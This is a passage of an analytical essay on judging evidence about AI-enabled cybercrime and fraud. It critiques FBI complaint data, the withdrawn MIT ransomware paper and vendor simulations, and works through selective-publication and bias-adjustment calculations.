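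PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that the category covers complaints that "contained references to" AI, a much weaker condition than its own headline suggests. A victim who believed a cloned voice would have no reason to mention AI, and the FBI warned that the figures could be too low. But a complaint can also mention AI because the scammers advertised it. Sophos describes a British victim who lost hundreds of thousands of pounds to a fake "AI-powered" investment platform after months of group chats in which different people appeared to be playing scripted characters. A complaint about that fraud would mention AI even if the criminals had used none.

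The figures still put a rough limit on how much AI could have added to reported fraud losses. Total losses rose 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million in reported AI-related losses, that would account for only about a fifth of the rise. The true share could be larger if many victims didn't recognise that AI was involved. Next year's figures will give the first indication of a trend.

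Insurers have a different interest, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk and lose customers if they overestimate it. Their claims records can give a verified cost for an attack, which a complaint form can't. But the records cover only insured victims, and the cost of an attack doesn't show whether the attacker used AI.

Criminal forums show what attackers want to buy. Sophos has monitored them since 2023 and has found sellers offering AI voice bots for phone fraud, as well as stolen or resold access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. It also found a recruiter looking for an AI prompt engineer. ReliaQuest saw subscriptions to criminal chatbots at $15 to $50 a month and custom-built tools at $1,500 to more than $8,000. The low prices suggest that cost deters few criminals.

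Sophos also found forum users who dismissed AI or worried that it would take their work. These users have no reason to reassure the public, so their scepticism is useful evidence that adoption is uneven. Sellers' claims and enthusiastic customer reviews are much weaker evidence, since criminals advertise too. Academic researchers can read the same forums and have no product to sell, but they also see only what people choose to post, and the most capable attackers may not post at all.

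### What incidents say about expected harm

Incidents are more informative about harm per success than about the other three factors in the risk formula. Complaints provide dollar figures for the harm, and investigations reveal whose data the attackers took. Incidents also give lower limits for the number of attackers and the number of attempts. At least several hundred people tried to use Claude for hacking in a year, and one ARTEX user could pursue 292 targets at once.

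Reported incidents are a poor basis for estimating the chance of success, because failures are rarely recorded. Anthropic's November 2025 case is unusual because it gives both the number of targets and a rough idea of how many attacks succeeded. None of these sources can show how much AI increases any factor in the risk estimate, though they can rule out extreme claims about common crimes. For example, reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, so AI could not have multiplied fraud losses by ten that year unless something else had cut them drastically.

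The same reasoning fails for rare catastrophes, such as an attack with an engineered virus. If one analyst puts the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, the first gives a 96% probability to four years without one, and the second gives 99.6%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.04, so four such years would be very weak evidence for the lower estimate, even though the higher one implies ten times as much expected harm.

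A short list of known attempts adds little to an estimate of misuse risk, because people who plan mass murder hide their preparations and police may keep the plots they stop secret. The record from past years also reflects weaker models. Criminals were using ARTEX in attacks within a month of its July 2026 release, and the FBI warned about those attacks in November. A delay of a few months allows fraud to reach more victims before defenders catch up. If the misuse is catastrophic, the first clear evidence could be the event that safeguards were meant to prevent.

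## Commercial incentives and what gets published

A company can mislead the public about AI misuse without inventing data, by choosing which attacks to count, how to label them and which results to release. One of the clearest examples is a paper by MIT researchers and employees of Safe Security, which sells software for measuring cyber risk. The paper includes enough of its figures for readers to redo the main calculation.

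### Ten labels and 2,811 attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues) came out in April 2025 as a working paper of Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research centre at MIT's business school. It attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks (80.83%) to criminal groups that use AI.

The researchers labelled eight groups "AI-enabled" and counted everything those groups did in 2024, which produced the figure of 2,272 attacks out of 2,811. They described no test of any individual attack, though the figure sounds as if they had checked each one for AI.

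| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 |

The paper's total of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks is exactly the sum for these ten groups, so it apparently leaves out every other group. The 80.83% is therefore eight groups' share of the attacks by all ten. Elsewhere, the paper lists all ten as "AI-associated", and counting them all would have given 100% by the same method.

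So the result depends on ten yes-or-no judgements, however many attacks the gangs carried out. Relabelling LockBit alone would cut the figure to 52%. There was some outside evidence about FunkSec. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* reports that analysts judged the group had probably used AI to help develop its ransomware. If FunkSec were the only AI-enabled group, the figure would be 2.6%, and even that assumes AI played a part in all 74 of its attacks.

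The references for the other labels are weak. For Akira, Siegel and colleagues cited a web page with a title describing the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is not evidence about 2024. They also wrote that AI-generated phishing emails had increased by over 1,000% since 2022. Their source is a security company's press release, and its title gives a 1,265% increase in phishing emails without specifying that AI wrote them.

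### What the critics got right

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who responds to incidents, called the findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He said the paper claimed without evidence that almost every major ransomware group uses AI. Marcus Hutchins, who halted the WannaCry malware outbreak in 2017, objected to the paper's definition of "AI-powered". In his reading, it covered any group known to use AI for anything, and the paper never explained how its authors knew which groups did. Under such a definition, all of a gang's attacks would count as AI-powered if it had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note.

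This objection is enough to discard the 80.83% figure. The critics also complained that the paper included long-defunct malware. It presents Emotet, which Beaumont said had not existed for years, as an example of AI-like spreading, and it lists WannaCry as AI-powered. These errors are good reasons to distrust the authors' understanding of AI, but they don't affect the percentage, which covers only the ten gangs with attacks recorded in 2024.

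Beaumont and Hutchins also said that many of the named groups did not use AI. Their opinion carries some weight because they had tracked some of these groups for years, but AI use is hard to rule out when attackers can run it on their own computers. Beaumont had firmer evidence about how gangs break in. In a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he wrote that responders keep finding stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is evidence that AI is not behind most break-ins, but a gang that gets in with a stolen password could still use AI later in the attack.

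### Financial ties and disclosure

The title page listed two of the four authors as Safe Security staff: Vidit Baxi, a co-founder, and Sharavanan Raajah, a threat researcher. The paper contained no statement about funding or conflicts of interest.

There were other ties to disclose. Safe Security lists Michael Siegel, the paper's first author and the MIT centre's director, on its Technical Advisory Board, though it is unclear whether he held that role in April 2025. Techzine reported that the company was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on its board. Techzine may have meant the advisory board, which is not a board of directors. Even then, the company's list does not confirm that two MIT professors are members, because Siegel's title on the paper is principal research scientist and the only other person listed as an academic is a cryptography professor whose university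 is not named.

The funding claim is also hard to check. According to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *join us* page, members contribute $45,000 a year and fund most of the centre's research, but this does not establish that Safe Security was a member. Safe Security's *Business operations and technology leader Suja Chandrasekaran joins SAFE’s Board of Advisors* separately advertised algorithms "co-developed with MIT".

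The company's interest is clearest in the paper's advice. Siegel and colleagues recommended automated, AI-driven measurement of cyber risk, which is close to what Safe Security sells, and cited the company's website in support. This does not prove that the company influenced the 80.83% figure, but a reader who saw MIT's name on the cover had little reason to suspect that the recommendations favoured a co-author's business.

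### The withdrawal

The centre promoted the number as an established finding. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) said the researchers "were able to determine" that AI now powers 80% of ransomware attacks. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on the trade site SecureWorld, that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

Beaumont's criticism spread that autumn, about six months after publication. MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". The school also gave its own article about the research a more neutral title, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. The article, by Church, has an editor's note explaining that it no longer refers to the paper.

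Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it" and that companies can prepare. These points are defensible but much weaker than the paper's subtitle, and if researchers still need a way to measure AI use, the 80.83% figure was not a measurement of it.

Siegel also said his team was working as fast as possible on an updated version. More than a year later, on December 1, 2026, the centre's public list of papers, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *CAMS Research Framework*, included no revision. The centre keeps some papers for members, so a revision may exist that the public can't see. Its newsletter for the last quarter of 2025 mentioned neither the withdrawal nor an update. In early 2026, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (2026) announced a €700,000 grant, shared with two European partners. The funded project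 aims in part to distinguish AI-driven threats from conventional ones, which the withdrawn paper had needed a method to do.

### Who gains from which number

Safe Security and Palo Alto Networks both sell more when the threat looks large, and Palo Alto Networks turned its 25-minute simulation into sales material. Other parties gain from high estimates in some situations and low ones in others.

| Party | What a high estimate offers | What a low estimate offers |
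|---|---|---|
| Security companies | More demand for protection | Little, unless it shows that their product works |
| AI developers | Publicity for a capable model; support for rules that may burden rivals | Easier release and less exposure to liability |
| Evaluators paid by developers | More demand for testing | Better relations with the client |
| AI safety groups | Donations and political attention | Credit, if their proposed safeguards caused the fall |
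| Security staff at ordinary companies | Bigger budgets | Less pressure to change their defences |

AI developers have the most complicated incentives. A developer that needs to show its model is safe to release may also want customers to know how capable it is, and a report that criminals or spies found the model useful advertises that capability. The developer can make both points by describing a dangerous attack and then explaining how it stopped the attackers.

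Regulation gives some vendors another motive. If a law requires costly safety testing, a large company can afford it more easily than a small one, and a developer that keeps its models on its own servers can comply more easily than one that lets anyone download them. After Anthropic's November 2025 report on the Chinese spying campaign, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta released open models, so it also stood to gain if people believed him. His accusation is not evidence about whether the attack happened as Anthropic described it.

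Because of these mixed motives, readers cannot correct every developer's estimate in the same direction. Even within one document, a developer may understate the risk when it says safeguards have reduced it to an acceptable level, and overstate a new model's hacking ability when it says the model far surpasses its predecessors.

Outside evaluators are less exposed to these pressures, but not free of them. A commercial testing company that embarrasses a developer may not get the next contract. Even the UK AI Security Institute, a public body, depends on developers for access. Evaluators can also have an incentive to report worrying results, because clients and governments have little reason to keep paying for evaluations that never find any.

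Safety groups raise money from people who worry about AI, and their staff may have spent years arguing that the danger is serious, so they would find it awkward to publish evidence that it is small. Having funders with opposing interests can help. The backers of Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, included both the AI developers' forum and Sentinel Bio, which funds work to prevent biological catastrophes. These backers might have preferred different results.

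### How sponsorship changes results

Medicine has the best evidence on sponsorship, because researchers have compared thousands of company-funded studies with others. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked (plausible range about 1.2 to 1.4), so if half of independent studies reported this, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (about 1.2 to 1.5).

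Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well sponsored and other studies randomized patients or kept track of them, and the sponsored studies did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often. A checklist of good methods would therefore miss much of the difference between sponsored and other studies.

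Some of that difference may be innocent, because companies may test the treatments most likely to work. But they can also compare a new drug with a weak alternative or leave disappointing trials unpublished. Choosing the alternative in a drug trial is like choosing the baseline in a test of misuse uplift, such as spam or an expert's email in the phishing experiment.

Nobody has done a comparable review of AI misuse studies, and the figure of 1.27 should not be applied to them. The effect could well be larger there, because drug companies usually have to register their trials and include a control group, while a security company can stage an attack without doing either and decide afterwards whether to announce it.

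Companies' choice of which results to publish can mislead readers even if every published number is accurate. Suppose ten companies test how much an AI tool speeds up an attack and get multipliers of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 8 and 14. The average is 4, but if only the companies with the two highest results publish them, readers see an average of 11.

### Which threats companies report

Security companies also select which real attacks to write about. In *A Tale of Two Cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) collected roughly 700 public threat reports from about a decade, most of them by commercial firms and the rest by independent research centres. About 13% of the commercial reports discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, and only about 4% made such an attack their main subject. The researchers also tracked which firms covered three operations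 against civil society groups, and how.

Their explanation is that firms mostly look for threats to customers who can afford their services, then publish only some of what they find, favouring sophisticated attackers and prominent victims. The published cases therefore serve partly as advertising.

Nobody knows what share of all attacks targets civil society, so the 13% alone does not prove neglect. The independent centres are not a neutral comparison, because one of them, the Citizen Lab, specialises in attacks on civil society, and Deibert directs it. But the two-stage explanation is plausible, and it applies readily to AI. If a firm is more likely to publish a case because the attacker used AI, AI will be more common in its reports than in its files. Frauds against people who can't afford an investigator may not appear in its reports or its files.

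Surveys of losses avoid the problem of firms choosing cases, but they can produce wild numbers for another reason. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys*, showed how a few answers can dominate an estimate. A researcher asks a sample of people how much they lost, takes the average and multiplies it by the population:

estimated national loss = (total reported losses / number of respondents) × population

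In a survey of 1,000 people representing 200 million adults, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. One unverified claim of a $50,000 loss therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate, and one of $7,500 adds $1.5 billion.

Exaggerated losses in a survey do not cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss to balance an inflated one. Most people lose nothing, so a survey may include only a few victims. A larger sample helps only if the researchers also check the extreme answers. In a 2006 identity theft survey by the US Federal Trade Commission, two respondents gave answers that would have added $37 billion to the estimate, more than all the other answers combined.

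A method this unstable will sometimes produce a huge number by chance, and a company with something to sell has a strong incentive to publicise it. Florêncio and Herley's criticism therefore does not depend on anyone having cheated. Both researchers worked for Microsoft, which sold security software, so their conclusion did not help their employer's sales. That makes their criticism more persuasive, though anyone can check the arithmetic.

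### Reasons not to dismiss vendors

In *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, Forrester, an advisory firm whose clients include corporate security teams, defends the reports in which AI developers describe misuse of their own models. It argues that security staff who dismiss such reports as hype will miss early signs of autonomous attacks, because "only the LLM providers have that visibility". It also points out that security professionals spent years complaining about companies that hid their breaches, so it would be odd to punish those that disclose misuse.

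Forrester calls the reports marketing, meant to reassure customers that the developer detected the abuse, stopped it and improved its safeguards. It also suggests that security leaders use them as "ammo" to get bigger budgets. This advice is useful to Forrester's clients, but it gives them a reason to repeat alarming reports without examining them.

If only Anthropic can see the conversations, only Anthropic can notice a new kind of misuse in them, which is a good reason to read its reports. But nobody outside can check whether it counted correctly, so exclusive access is a poor reason to believe its numbers. Forrester's argument therefore works best for claims that something happened at least once, since a single well-documented case can establish them. It gives much weaker support to claims about how often something happens or how much AI contributed.

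The MIT case only modestly supports the argument that reputation keeps vendors honest. According to that argument, a company that repeatedly raises false alarms should lose the trust of its customers, who are often experts themselves. Outside experts forced a withdrawal, but it took about six months, and the centre's visible losses were small. In the newsletter that announced the €700,000 grant, the centre also welcomed two new members, including Cisco, and described the quarter as one of its most consequential. Any members or partners who left quietly would not appear there.

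The press also imposed little penalty. According to Pixel Envy, a TechRadar writer reported that "only 20% of ransomware is not powered by A.I." and later covered the paper's collapse without mentioning the earlier story.

Reputation also encourages accuracy most when outsiders can check a claim, because a vendor can otherwise avoid embarrassment by being vague. Siegel and colleagues named the gangs and printed the counts, so people who tracked those gangs could challenge them. Palo Alto Networks disclosed too little about its 25-minute attack for anyone to do the same.

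A claim can serve a company's commercial interests and still be true. The Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece criticised both the ransomware paper and Anthropic's report on the Chinese spying campaign, and argued that AI was unlikely to replace human attackers any time soon. One of its reasons was that developers can cut off attackers who misuse their models, while models that attackers run themselves may be less reliable. The ARTEX campaigns of 2026, run mostly on cheap Chinese models, showed that Anthropic's warning about where attacks were heading was more accurate than the sceptics' forecast.

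## Calculating how much weight to give a vendor simulation

A vendor's simulation can be strong evidence for one claim and almost no evidence for another, so readers first have to decide which claim they are judging. "An AI agent can steal data from a network like this one" is a claim about what is possible, while "AI agents usually succeed at this" is a claim about how often they do. "More companies will lose data to AI agents next year" also depends on how many criminals try.

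### Possible, frequent or widespread

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports each of these claims. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the result if the claim is false.

Barring error or fraud, one successful simulated attack shows that the attack is possible under the conditions the testers describe. But Palo Alto Networks disclosed so little about the network in its 25-minute attack that readers learn only that AI could carry out such an attack on some network.

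One success is much weaker evidence of how often an attack works. Suppose a reader wants to know whether the success rate is 90% or 10%. If the testers ran the attack once and it worked, the likelihood ratio is 9 in favour of the higher rate. If they kept trying until it worked, they would have had a success to report at either rate, so the ratio is 1. When a vendor doesn't give the number of runs, readers can't tell which ratio is closer to correct. Even if the testers ran the attack only once, a lot of doubt remains, because an attack that works only 5% of the time will sometimes work on the first try.

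The likelihood ratio for the number of people who will attempt the attack is close to 1, because the laboratory result would be much the same whether ten criminals or ten thousand wanted to use the method. A successful run is direct evidence about only one of the four risk factors that Murray and colleagues estimate, the chance of success, and only against the target the testers built. A cheap, easy attack may well attract more people, but finding out how many requires evidence about criminals.

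### What the vendor would have published anyway

A reader also has to consider how the result came to be public. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay from Read the Sequences on reasoning from selected facts, uses the example of a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, with heads and tails equally likely to be the favoured side. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

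*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a follow-up essay, calculates how confident the listener should be that the coin favours heads. If the speaker had always planned to report those three flips, the probability is 89%. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 6%. The same true statement can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chooses what to report.

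Suppose, with invented figures, that a vendor would publish a dramatic result with probability 0.9 if AI's uplift is high and 0.6 if it is low. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that uplift was high (odds of 1 to 4) should raise that to about 27% (odds of 1.5 to 4), which is a small change even if the result looks spectacular.

A vendor could reach a probability as high as 0.6 without dishonesty by trying several set-ups and announcing the best one. In another invented example, each attempt has a 44% chance of a dramatic result if uplift is high and a 20% chance if it is low.

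| Attempts before publishing | Chance of a dramatic result if uplift is high | Chance if uplift is low | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 20% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 90% | 59% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 89% | 1.1 |

After ten attempts, the vendor will almost certainly have a dramatic result to announce, so the announcement is almost no evidence of high uplift. The table assumes that the vendor doesn't disclose the other attempts. If it disclosed all ten, readers would have much better evidence than a single test could provide.

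A vendor's silence can also be evidence. With the original figures, the vendor stays silent with probability 0.1 if uplift is high and 0.4 if it is low, so silence should cut the odds of high uplift to a quarter of what they were, a bigger change than the announcement would have caused. But readers rarely know that a company ran a test and did not announce the result.

The same reasoning supports giving more weight to a result the publisher would have preferred not to find. If a developer that wants to release a model would report dangerous uplift with probability 0.5 when it exists and 0.1 when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio of such a report is 5. Amazon's finding that its model gave material help with radiological plans deserves some of this extra weight. The extra weight should be smaller when a developer also gains from seeming to have a powerful model.

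A vendor's results can still be informative after the vendor has filtered them. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 is still above 1, and readers who know the vendor's rule for publishing can correct for the filtering. Read the Sequences warns against using the idea of filtered evidence as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument.

Selective publication also tends to distort the size of an effect more than its direction. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) describes a statistical method for correcting published results. For one medical study, the method gave a probability of at least 94% that the effect was in the reported direction, but only about a 32% chance that an exact repeat would again find a statistically significant effect in that direction. According to the paper, such methods can be very sensitive to their assumptions, and selective reporting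 makes this worse. The methods also need many comparable studies, which do not yet exist for AI misuse.

### Correcting for bias in the test itself

A vendor that publishes every result can still get a number that is too high because of how it ran the test. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they combine studies of uneven quality. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, proposed a method with four steps:

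1. Define the target question, including the people, the comparison and the outcome that matter for the decision.
2. Describe an ideal version of each study, with the same aims but no flaws in how the researchers carried it out.
3. Compare the real study with its ideal version to find internal biases.
4. Compare the ideal version with the target question to find external biases.

For the 25-minute attack, the target question might be how much AI shortens the time ransomware gangs need to steal data from ordinary companies. In the ideal version of the study, equally skilled teams would attack the same laboratory network with and without AI, and the vendor would report every run. The simulation had no human team, which is an internal bias. The laboratory network introduces an external bias, because even a perfect trial there might not show what happens at a company with security staff.

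Several assessors then estimate the size of each bias. For an internal bias, Turner and colleagues ask them how large an effect the bias could produce if the treatment did nothing. Each assessor gives a range they think is twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it.

This is a useful question to ask about headline multipliers. In the earlier invented example, an intrusion lasted 48 hours but took only 4 hours of work. A company that compared its laboratory time with the duration of real cases like that one would find a 12-fold speedup even if its testers used no AI.

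Assessors should base their estimates on how the study was done, not how large its result was. An assessor who discounts a 20-fold result because 20 sounds too high is letting their prior opinion decide what the evidence shows. For external biases, Turner and colleagues recommend that assessors not see the results.

Inflation multiplies a ratio, so the calculation is easier with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Write *s* for the study's standard error, which measures its random error, and *u* for the standard deviation of the assessors' uncertainty about the inflation, both on the log scale. Then

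adjusted estimate = ln(reported ratio) − ln(expected inflation)

adjusted variance = *s*² + *u*²

weight = 1 / adjusted variance

The first line corrects the number, and the second makes it less certain. Some biases need a different correction because they grow with the true effect. For example, if people in a trial's control group secretly use AI, the trial understates AI's benefit, but this causes no error if AI has no benefit.

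Turner and colleagues tried their method on eight studies of an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. Only one was a randomised trial. Adjusting for bias moved the combined estimate by about 10%, towards a larger benefit, and almost tripled its variance. The largest study was among those that lost the most weight in the combined estimate, because its random error had been small and uncertainty about bias made up most of its new variance.

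Vendor simulations can lose weight when they use an unrealistic target or a poor baseline. A company can run an automated attack hundreds of times and get a very precise average, but repetition doesn't correct either problem.

### A worked example

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a randomised trial finds that AI makes attackers twice as likely to succeed at a hard task, with a standard error of 0.4 on the log scale. A vendor's simulation finds that AI makes them 20 times as likely to succeed, with a standard error of 0.2 on the same scale.

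If a reader pools the two results without adjustment, the trial gets a weight of 1/0.4², or 6.25, and the vendor gets 1/0.2², or 25. The vendor therefore has 80% of the total weight, and the combined estimate is 12.6 times. This estimate makes little sense because it is outside both 95% ranges, which are 0.9 to 4.4 for the trial and 13.5 to 29.6 for the vendor.

A common remedy is a random-effects model, which allows for real differences between studies and gives a combined estimate of about 6.5 here. However, *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) explains that the model assumes a study's features don't predict whether its result will be too high or too low. In this case, a reader can reasonably make that prediction from the fact that the vendor had no human baseline and sells protection against the attack.

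Suppose the assessors expect the vendor's set-up to inflate its result by a factor of 4, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, so they think there is about a two-thirds chance that the factor is between 1.5 and 11. Adjusting for this lowers the vendor's estimate from 20 to 5 and raises its variance from 0.04 to 1.04. The estimate's share of the weight drops to 13%, and the combined estimate is about 2.3.

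The trial may also be out of date. In RAND's rerun, Sperisen and colleagues found that newer agents could solve challenges that had defeated most people using 2025 chatbots, which is a good reason to adjust for age. If the reader adds a standard deviation of 1 to the trial as well, its variance rises from 0.16 to 1.16. The vendor's share of the weight then rises back to about 53%, and the combined estimate is about 3.2.

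| Method | Trial's share of weight | Vendor's share of weight | Combined estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | 20% | 80% | 12.6 | 8.9 to 18 |
| Vendor adjusted for bias | 87% | 13% | 2.3 | 1.1 to 4.7 |
| Trial also adjusted for age | 47% | 53% | 3.2 | 0.8 to 14 |

The vendor's evidence gets more weight in the third row than in the second only because the trial became a less reliable guide to current models. The final range, which combines both studies, includes both no uplift and a 10-fold uplift. A new trial would help more than refining the calculation further.

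Newer models will probably help attackers more than those in the trial did, but adding only uncertainty to the trial also assumes that they are equally likely to help less. If the reader expects newer models to double the trial's ratio from 2 to 4, the combined estimate rises to about 4.5. The example also assumes that the vendor tested a current model. A simulation from early 2025, such as the 25-minute attack, would need an adjustment for age too.

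### How much the assumptions matter

The assessors' figure for inflation strongly affects the result, especially when there is no recent trial to compare with the vendor's claim.

| Expected inflation of vendor's result | Combined estimate with a recent trial | Combined estimate with an old trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 2-fold | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 4-fold | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 2.0 |

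(The standard deviation of the inflation is 1 in every row.)

People who disagree about the vendor's bias still get similar answers when the trial is recent, but when it is old, their answers depend largely on how biased they think the vendor is. Anyone who publishes such a calculation should therefore include a table like this instead of a single number.

The uncertainty about the inflation can matter more than its expected size. If a reader with a recent trial divides the vendor's result by 4 but treats that correction as exact, the vendor's result still gets 80% of the weight and the combined estimate is 4.2. If the reader makes no correction but adds the standard deviation of 1, the estimate is 2.7. Dividing a vendor's number by 4 is not enough, because the result would still look far more precise than it is.

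A reader can also discount the same fault twice. If the assessors' 4-fold figure already allows for the vendor having published its best run, the reader should not correct for selective publication again. Turner and colleagues recommend dealing with publication bias first and then assessing the studies that remain.

### Pooling only like with like

This arithmetic is valid only if both studies measure the same quantity. The worked example assumes the trial and the simulation both estimated how much AI multiplies the chance of success at the same task. Real studies rarely match this closely. For example, it would be meaningless to average a 100-fold gain in speed, a 4.5-fold rise in clicks and a 2.53-fold rise in marks for a written plan.

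Two speed figures may not be comparable either. The fourfold speedup in BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* comes from comparing real cases in different years, whereas the 100-fold figure comes from comparing a laboratory attack with real cases. Averaging 4 and 100 would not give a better estimate of AI's effect on speed, because neither comparison isolates that effect.

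When studies measure different things, a reader can still use each one for a different part of the risk formula.

### Counting each experiment once

Repeated citations can give one experiment far too much influence. If five articles repeat a result with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a reader who treats them as independent evidence will multiply the odds by 1.5 five times, for a total factor of about 7.6. In the worked example with a recent trial, counting the vendor's adjusted result five times would raise its share of the weight from 13% to 43%.

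The 25-minute figure shows how easily this can happen. In November 2024, Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Predicts the Year of Disruption and Other Top Threats* (2024) predicted that data theft would take as little as 25 minutes in some incidents in 2025, making attacks "over 100x faster". Three months later, the company reported a simulation that took exactly 25 minutes. The company may have based the forecast on a simulation it had already run. If it ran the simulation afterwards, the testers knew what figure their employer had predicted. Either way, the forecast and the simulation are not independent evidence.

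In her September 2025 article, De Angelo wrote that "experts predict" some incidents could take under 30 minutes. She linked to the company's own forecast, whose listed contributors all work for Unit 42. A reader could easily have mistaken the prediction for outside support.

Descriptions of the result also changed as it spread. Palo Alto Networks' *Five Security Concerns in 2025 for CISOs and How to Address Them*, a guide for security chiefs, states that internal simulations "reduced time to exfiltration from a median of two days to just 25 minutes". This supports the inference that the company used the two-day figure from real cases as its baseline. But the wording suggests that the researchers timed the same attack with and without AI, a test the company has never described.

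In December 2025, Whitmore (2025) cited the figure in written testimony to a US House committee on behalf of Palo Alto Networks. Whitmore described it as research showing that AI can compress a "multi-day ransomware campaign" into about 25 minutes, including reconnaissance and compromise. In the company's original account, the 25 minutes began at the initial compromise. If "reconnaissance" means studying the victim before breaking in, Whitmore credited the AI with work that the 25 minutes did not cover.

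To avoid double counting, a reader can trace each citation back to its source and ask whether an error in the original test would make all the later statements wrong. If it would, the statements count as one source.

Separate experiments can share a bias. Suppose ten vendors each run a simulation, and all of them compare an undefended laboratory with real intrusions. If their biases were independent, the ten results together would get 61% of the weight in the worked example with a recent trial. If they all have the same bias, of unknown size, they get only about 14%, barely more than a single vendor would. Averaging ten results removes most of the random error but none of the shared bias. Turner and colleagues similarly argue that adding more medical studies with a common flaw can improve precision only up to a limit.

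### Are the discounts arbitrary?

The 4-fold inflation in the worked example is somebody's opinion, and a vendor could object to it for that reason. Villner and Bottai warn that if the experts are wrong, the adjusted result will be wrong in the same way.

A reader who refuses to choose a discount still makes an assumption about the vendor's bias. Taking the result at face value assumes the inflation is exactly zero, and ignoring it assumes the bias is so uncertain that the result contains no information. Turner and colleagues argue that researchers make even stronger judgements when they exclude some studies "on somewhat arbitrary grounds" and treat the rest as perfect. An explicit discount at least lets other people see the assumption and change it.

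People's discounts may also differ less than the objection suggests. In the study of Rhesus-negative women, the four assessors' separate judgements led to combined odds ratios of 0.25, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.31, which all imply a substantial benefit. This is limited reassurance, because the assessors were the paper's own authors. *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases* compared experts' opinions about medical trials with estimates drawn from large collections of past trials, and found the opinions useful but imperfect.

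In *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019) have experts start from data on past studies and adjust for the details of the new one. Nobody has collected such data for AI misuse. The medical evidence on company sponsorship suggests the probable direction of the bias, but not its size for a staged cyberattack.

*Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods that start from a conclusion and calculate what someone would have to believe beforehand to reach it. A reader can do the same with discounts. In the worked example with an old trial, the combined estimate reaches 5 only if the reader expects the vendor to have inflated the effect by less than about 1.8-fold. With a recent trial, it reaches 5 only if the reader expects the vendor to have *understated* the effect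 by a factor of almost 100. People who can't agree on a discount may still agree that one of these beliefs is plausible and the other isn't.

### When a laboratory run understates the danger

Real attackers have some advantages over testers. They can spend months on a target, choose the weakest of a thousand companies and switch to a better model when one comes out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that automated tests are poor at modelling real misuse, because people interact with the AI and keep adapting. An agent that fails in a laboratory might succeed with occasional help from a person.

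A failed simulation doesn't prove safety, because it may have left out things that would help a real attacker. A dramatic success shouldn't be taken at face value either, since the same simulation may have left out defenders, alarms and the need to find a way in. Assessors have to consider both kinds of omission.

Bias adjustment allows for the possibility that the vendor's result was too low. In the worked example, an expected inflation of 4 with a standard deviation of 1 leaves about an 8% chance of this. Assessors who think attackers' advantages matter more can choose a lower expected inflation, even one below 1, which would raise the vendor's estimate. They should explain which feature of the test justifies their choice. Attackers' resourcefulness is not by itself a reason to think that a test understated uplift, because attackers without AI are just as resourceful.

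### Acting on weak evidence

The most persuasive reason to pay attention to vendor simulations is that better evidence may come too late to prevent harm. A large trial takes months, but attackers can start using a new model the day it comes out. Vendors have sometimes been right before anyone could confirm it, as Anthropic was about the direction of autonomous attacks.

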